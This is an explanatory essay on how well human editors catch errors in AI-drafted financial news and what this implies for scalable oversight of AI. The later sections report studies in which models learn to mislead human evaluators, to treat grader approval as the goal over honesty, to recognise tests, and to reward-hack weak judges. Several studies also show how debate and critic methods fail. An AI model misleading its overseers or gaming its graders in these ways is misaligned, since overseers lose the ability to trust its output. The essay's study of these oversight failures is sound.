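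Reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Suppose half the errors are visible slips, which each of two reviewers catches 90% of the time, and the other half are hard errors, which each catches 30% of the time. Each reviewer catches 60% of all errors. Together they catch 99% of the slips but only 51% of the hard errors, or 75% in total.

More generally, let ρ be the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same errors. The joint catch rate is then

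1 − [(1 − d)² + ρd(1 − d)]

| Correlation between misses (ρ) | Two reviewers with d = 60% catch |
|---|---|
| 0 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 77% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 1 | 60% |

Jain and colleagues found a large loss of this kind. In the study's first round, individual workers judged 75.1% of sentences correctly. Using the majority verdict for each sentence, which five or six workers had rated on average, raised this only to 80.6%. If five such workers had made unrelated mistakes, the majority would have been right about 90% of the time.

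AI reviewers share blind spots too. In Litvak's main comparison, seven errors escaped all eleven systems. If the systems' misses had been unrelated, the chance of even one error escaping them all would have been only about 1.5%. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two criticisms of the same paper by different AI models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because the AI lists were shorter, which raises the percentage. But if two lists of five had matched as often as the human reviews did, the figure would have been only about 5%. A human and an AI overlapped at about that rate, so a desk with one reviewer, human or AI, would probably gain more from adding the other kind than a second of the same kind.

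A second reviewer also brings more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly stops 5% of sound drafts, and either can stop a draft, together they stop up to 9.75%. Out of 980 sound drafts, that is up to 96, compared with 49 for one reviewer. Holding a draft only when both object would nearly eliminate false alarms if the two reviewers' false alarms were unrelated, but the catch rate would then fall to 36%.

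Two reviewers will duplicate less of each other's work if they do different jobs. One could compare every figure with its source while the other reads the release without the draft and lists what the story has to include. They should also work without seeing each other's marks, because an editor who knows a colleague has approved the draft may check it less carefully.

### Answering before seeing the draft

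"Cognitive forcing" designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) was an early test of these designs. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, and picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of several forcing designs, which made them do things like give their own answer first or wait for the suggestion.

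The table shows what people did when the AI had picked the wrong ingredient.

| | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | – | 49% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of right choices, but people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Over all the questions, the designs made almost no difference to accuracy (57% compared with 56%). People also found them more complex to use. The results pool the different designs, which did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude that answering first works best.

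Later tests have been less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving their final judgment, some people answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and others did neither. Those asked only about assumptions missed the fewest errors, but the difference from people asked nothing was not statistically significant. Doing both did not help more. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, but those who got only the what-if questions missed the most errors. Editors' opinions of a new checklist may also be a poor guide to whether it works.

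*AI Watchdog* found that three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in 373 people's decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. But in the nudge trial, cues about how far to trust each recommendation improved physicians' diagnoses. The designs and tasks vary too much to say which prompt would suit a news desk.

Ghosh and colleagues asked their questions after people had seen the draft. In a stricter version, an editor would read the release and write down the three or four facts the story must contain before opening the draft. That would directly address omissions, because the editor would already be looking for a fact the draft leaves out, such as a forecast cut. Because this is slow, publishers might reserve it for stories that could move a price.

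### Standing tests with planted errors

A publisher can put known errors into a small share of its everyday drafts and record whether the editors find them. The software has to restore the correct text after sign-off, whatever the editor did, so that no planted error reaches readers.

Planting errors in drafts, and withholding the fee when an editor misses one, gives editors a reason to check even when the model rarely makes mistakes. In Bastani and Cachon's example, when one draft in a hundred was faulty, the fee per draft had to exceed $200 to make checking worthwhile. If the publisher also plants an error in one draft in twenty, nearly 6% of drafts contain an error and the fee has to exceed only about $34. Editors would also get the feedback they normally lack. Money and feedback together roughly doubled how often Shaw and Nave's participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers, though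 the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Planting errors in drafts takes a while to give a precise estimate of how many errors editors catch. A desk with 1,000 drafts a year would plant about 50 errors at a rate of one per 20 drafts. If the editors found 30 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The desk also has to count false alarms, because editors who expect planted errors may start to change correct sentences.

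The kind of errors planted matters as much as the number. Typing mistakes would mostly test proofreading, and Litvak's experience suggests that a first set is likely to be too easy. Removing the mention of a lowered forecast, or changing "the company expects" to "the company will", would test the checks that fail most often. Planting errors in live drafts tests the whole desk. Vold describes a related plan at Fjell-Ljom to test the AI system itself, using a fixed set of journalistic tests that the newspaper can rerun whenever it changes a model, prompt or workflow.

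### Limits on items per reviewer

Limiting how many drafts one person may approve in a day gives that person time to check each one. The publisher can easily calculate the cost, since it has to hire more reviewers or publish less.

The workers in Jain and colleagues' first round searched the web to rate about 25 sentences an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes. At that speed, an article with ten factual sentences takes 24 minutes, and one person can check 20 articles in an eight-hour day. The Quartz byline had 52 articles on the day Waugh counted. An editor with the source already open would be faster, so 20 is only a rough guide to what the limit might be.

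Time alone doesn't guarantee accuracy. Those workers still got a quarter of their ratings wrong, and an editor with 24 minutes per story may spend that time editing the prose. A limit works best with a record that the editor opened the sources.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

In most of these designs, a person makes the final decision after seeing an AI's output. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments, nearly all of which worked that way. It measures each effect with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the typical spread of individual results.

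People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). The losses came in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a draft. In tasks that involved creating something, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though this could be due to chance.

The effect of combining people and AI also depended on which did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI did better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who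 are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

The update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, with almost entirely different studies from their earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments could have differed in other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

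A financial firm may have to keep a person in the process for legal reasons even if the AI alone would be more accurate, but it can still choose what that person does. Jain and colleagues tested one way to divide the work. They ran their AI checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. They accepted its verdict when confidence was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, to people.

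The AI alone judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while the majority verdict among people was correct for 80.6%. Dividing the sentences between the AI and people by confidence raised accuracy to 89.3%, and showing people the quotations raised it to 91.3%. The researchers chose the 62% confidence cutoff because it worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

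This saves most of the human effort, but people never see the sentences where the AI is confident but wrong, so even perfect reviewers would not have caught them. Based on the published percentages, there were about 125 such sentences, roughly three-quarters of the mistakes that remained after the final improvement. The system would also miss a forecast cut that the draft left out, because the checker rates only the sentences in the draft.

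## What editorial sign-off shows about supervising AI at scale

Companies that train language models also depend on people to judge more output than they can check, a problem known as scalable oversight. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, define it as supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. But according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), supervision is already hard to scale when an AI agent acts faster than a person can review its work, or works on a subject the reviewer doesn't know.

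Most editors of AI market commentary have the skill to check it but not the time. With an hour and the company's release, an editor could check every figure in the manufacturer's earnings story. Sign-off is therefore a relatively easy case of scalable oversight, and its failures are a bad sign for harder cases, where reviewers lack the ability to check the work.

### Editors and human raters

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater's approval resembles an editor's, except that it also shapes the chatbot's later answers.

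Raters can be as rushed as editors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of somewhat under 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read once at 240 words a minute. In both jobs, the errors appear in fluent text, and companies reuse the approvals as evidence of quality. Bloomberg cited the share of its summaries that met its standards, and Wen and colleagues point out that AI companies use ratings from the public to train, evaluate and advertise their models.

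The comparison between editors and AI raters is limited because editors' mistakes are often easier to discover. Many can be found later because the facts are on record. For example, anyone can still look up what analysts expected Roadzen to earn. A rater, however, may be judging a research plan for which no correct answer exists. Outside readers can also catch errors that editors miss, as Futurism did with CNET's explainer, but they don't see most of the answers a model produces during training.

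A model in training also adapts to its judge, whereas a ready-made drafting model that a publisher buys doesn't change when an editor approves its work. The closest parallel in publishing is a promoter such as Lidingo, which revised its Galena draft to suit Seeking Alpha's feedback. Training repeats that cycle many thousands of times, and nobody has to intend to deceive.

Publishers can create the same pressure if they refine a model with experts' evaluations, as Bloomberg planned to. Even choosing between two models by how often editors approve their drafts has a similar effect. Suppose 10% of model A's drafts are faulty, and editors stop 60% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the sound ones. They approve 89.5% of A's drafts. Suppose 14% of model B's drafts are faulty, but the errors are so plausible that editors stop only 20% of the faulty drafts, along with the same 5% of sound ones. They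 approve 92.9% of B's drafts. A publisher that chose by approval rate would switch from A to B, and the share of its approved drafts that are faulty would rise from 4.5% to 12.1%.

### Training on approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on human approval makes a model's errors harder to catch. They recruited 35 people, mostly self-described teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge answers to reading questions. Another ten people, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators saw work the model produced before and after its training and didn't know which was which.

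The researchers trained the models with three reward signals. For the reading questions, one reward model was trained to imitate people's judgments of similar answers, and another on the public's preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the models were rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table gives the evaluators' catch rate, here the share of wrong outputs they recognized as wrong.

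| Task and reward signal | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, the public's preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

Training the model raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the signal, but hardly improved the share of correct outputs. The evaluators were as diligent as before. They used the full three minutes on reading questions before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

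The wrong outputs had become more convincing. In the reading task, the trained model backed wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote and were also harder to read. An editor who always checks the revenue but never the comparison period could have a similar effect on a model trained on that editor's approvals. The model would get the revenue right, but nothing in its training would discourage mistakes about the period.

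The flawed signal, rather than training itself, seems to have caused the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness, the models misled people far less often. A publisher that wants to improve its model would therefore do better to train it on verified facts than on editors' approvals. The experiment dates from 2024 and used small models, so its percentages don't describe current systems.

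*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model can come to treat the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, as the goal. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

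They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The documents about the grader changed the early version's behavior by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. Later versions also sided more with the grader against users or the developer in 14 coding tests about trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use. Their choices between other authorities changed comparatively little, so they weren't simply more responsive to any document.

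These were research versions rather than the model the public used, and the trend appeared on only some tasks. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognize such a test and choose the answer they expect the testers to want. Still, the result shows a weakness in using approval as evidence. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves just like one that aims to do what the developer intends, so even a long record of approvals can't distinguish them.

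### Judging work that has no answer key

An editor can settle a dispute about revenue by opening the company's release, but the release won't show whether "profit-taking" explains a price move. Much AI safety research is similarly hard to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and models judge it, using 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

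Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of colleagues outside the pair only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues raised this to 68% by using revised scores and counting only judgments made with strong confidence. Across all confidence levels, agreement after the discussions was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help.

The final test has 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. They estimated this by randomly drawing a score for each proposal from researchers in the other discussion pair and comparing the two. Agreement was 83% in the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

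The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time, and the lowest score was about 41%. Some models changed their estimates by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they scored near chance on this one. With 92 pairs, someone who guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the test can't rank these models reliably. Still, no model came close to the researchers' estimated 77%.

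People and Fable might both do better under other conditions. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable apparently couldn't search the web. The 77% figure also comes from unusually clear cases, and on ordinary pairs the experts barely agreed with each other.

Models do much better when someone can measure the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) had models design series of experiments for eight AI research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten faults, such as deception, in other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced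 researchers. Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because public benchmarks can show whether a fix works, so the result doesn't depend on fallible human judgment.

A market report contains both kinds of work. A publisher can test its editors on revenue figures because it knows the right answers. To test them on explanations of price moves, it would first have to measure how often they agree. If two editors working separately agree no more often than they would by chance, approval from either one isn't much evidence that an explanation is right.

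### Critique by a second model

Developers can also have a second model look for faults before a person or another model decides. This should work best if criticizing an answer is easier than producing one. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026), the old model GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7% of questions correctly, but a far stronger model agreed with 95.3% of its critiques. The study treated the stronger model's judgments as correct, so any mistake the two models shared counted as a success. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) reports that critiques from a weaker model improved a stronger model's answers, but poor critiques reduced the benefit.

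AI judges working alone often approve answers too readily. In *SLMJury* (2026), about 60% to 65% of the mistakes made by the three best small models were acceptances of wrong answers. That share depends on how many of the answers were wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic corrects this. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right, with or without an argument from a critic that could agree or disagree with the stronger model. The researchers tried five combinations of stronger and weaker models.

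The critic helped in three of the five, raising the judge's catch rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and leaving false alarms roughly unchanged. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers. The judge also checked far less on its own once it had the critic's opinion, and tended to summarize that opinion instead of testing it. Because both problems occurred together, Elasky and colleagues can't say which mattered more, and five combinations are too few to establish a rule. They suggest testing whether a critic outperforms the judge, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says, before relying on the critic.

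A publisher could run the same test on an AI fact-checker. It would plant errors, measure what share the checker and the editors each catch, and record how often editors open the sources with and without the checker's report. If they open fewer sources when the report finds nothing wrong, the checker is partly replacing their work. But these experiments used problems with definite answers, so they don't show how well critics would handle a market story that is accurate but misleading.

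### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than the truth when an opponent is looking for flaws. If that holds, the judge can assess the arguments without solving the whole problem.

Carro and colleagues tested debate on 10 scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements in three short turns each. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate, and human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement and answered questions, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

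The improvement is encouraging, but the final accuracy is low. The percentages correspond to 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. With so few people, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%, a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing. The study also recruited people so that about half began with a false belief about the subject, which left plenty of room for correction.

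Groups did better when they voted. With each person's vote weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Among AI judges, forcing a panel of three to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. This evidence suggests that a publisher with two or three reviewers would do better to collect separate verdicts than to hold a meeting.

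Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as an individual judge from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance.

A debater's style can also mislead a judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and decided who was guilty. In some versions, the researchers had one side use more jargon, give longer speeches, use logical fallacies or make a strong first impression. This moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the real culprit.

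Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average effect of such tricks is probably smaller than the study found. The study was also too small to show which of the four tricks worked. Still, a market report full of words such as "capitulation" and "accumulation" could plausibly sway a reviewer in the same way.

The best recent result for debate comes from training rather than one-off judgments. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to solve math problems, judged by a weaker Gemini model that was not told the right answers. In ordinary training, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions eventually fell, much as in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The judge became worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones because the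 model learned to exploit its mistakes.

The researchers then added a critic that earned reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap.

This worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favored longer arguments. The limit stopped this, but it also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly. An AI checker on a news desk could cause the same trouble if its developer rewarded it for every change an editor accepted.

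*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes having models cooperate to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that a weaker judge can verify. For example, if two models disagree about whether a regulator's announcement caused a token's price to fall, they might agree that the answer depends on whether the fall began before the announcement, which an editor can look up. The timing could rule out the announcement as the cause, but it wouldn't prove that the announcement was the cause.

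*Trustworthy Agentic AI* concludes that it is too early to rank debate against other oversight methods for AI agents in everyday use. The same seems true for publishing, since none of these experiments used market commentary.

### Accountability and false assurance

Defenders of sign-off often value it for accountability rather than its catch rate. FINRA's approval rule and the EU's exception for reviewed text both make an identifiable person or firm responsible for a publication. On this view, an investor who loses money needs someone to hold responsible and a regulator needs someone to question, and a language model can't fill either role. Sign-off still serves its purpose when reviewers miss an error, because that is when someone has to answer for the text.

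The Motley Fool accepted "ultimate responsibility" for JesterAI's articles and corrected the one on Roadzen within a day. But a publisher can accept responsibility without approving each story, as Emilio Salmeri does at Redazione Zero. Readers also can't tell from bylines such as "CNET Money Staff" and "JesterAI" who approved a text, even if the publisher knows.

Responsibility should also make reviewers more careful, but only if their mistakes are likely to be discovered. Suppose 2% of drafts are faulty and, as in Maier's newspaper survey, publishers correct about 2% of the errors that escape. The chance that skipping a check will lead to a correction is then 0.02 × 0.02, or 1 in 2,500. If an editor values the effort of a check at $2, as in Bastani and Cachon's example, the penalty for each corrected error would have to exceed $5,000 to make checking worthwhile. Professional pride probably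 motivates editors more than the fear of being caught.

Critics argue that human approval can make matters worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the person overseeing an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the person takes the blame despite having had little control. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability. Neither Elish nor Green was writing about financial publishing.

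Some published articles give readers false assurance, such as the Belgian Forbes articles that were labeled as reviewed when nobody had reviewed them. The EU's exception may add to the problem, because a reader who sees no AI label can't tell whether a reviewer spent an hour or nine minutes on the text.

There is less evidence that blame shifts to the reviewer. The closest example is CNET's remark that "humans make mistakes, too," which Vice read as blaming the editor. But if one of the 52 articles that Quartz published under one reporter's byline in a day caused a loss, readers would see that reporter's name, not the name of whoever decided how many articles to publish.

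Green's claim that people can't do the oversight is too strong for some of this work. Professionals in Bishop and McDaid's experiment corrected 72% of the errors in a workbook, and pathologists with the tissue in front of them rarely adopted an AI's wrong prediction. People seem able to oversee AI when they have the evidence at hand and enough time to use it. Green's own remedy allows for such cases, since he would require agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Neither FINRA nor the EU asks publishers or brokers for such evidence.

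Others treat human approval as one safeguard among several and want to know how much each contributes. Elasky and colleagues, for example, recommend testing a critic and its judge before use, and Fjell-Ljom's editors plan to test the newspaper's AI system. In this view, a signature identifies who is responsible, but finding out how many errors that person is likely to catch requires a test.

The evidence on factual errors favors this position. Jain and colleagues could tell that dividing sentences between people and an AI checker raised accuracy because they had also measured each one's accuracy alone.

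A catch rate can become a target, much as approval did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. If a publisher pays editors for finding planted errors and always plants wrong dates, the editors will get better at finding wrong dates and may neglect other errors. The publisher would have to keep changing the kinds of error it plants.

Planting errors to test editors doesn't work for some claims. A publisher can plant a wrong revenue figure because it knows the right one, but it usually doesn't know why a token fell or whether someone secretly paid a source. It therefore can't tell whether an editor was right to approve such a claim.
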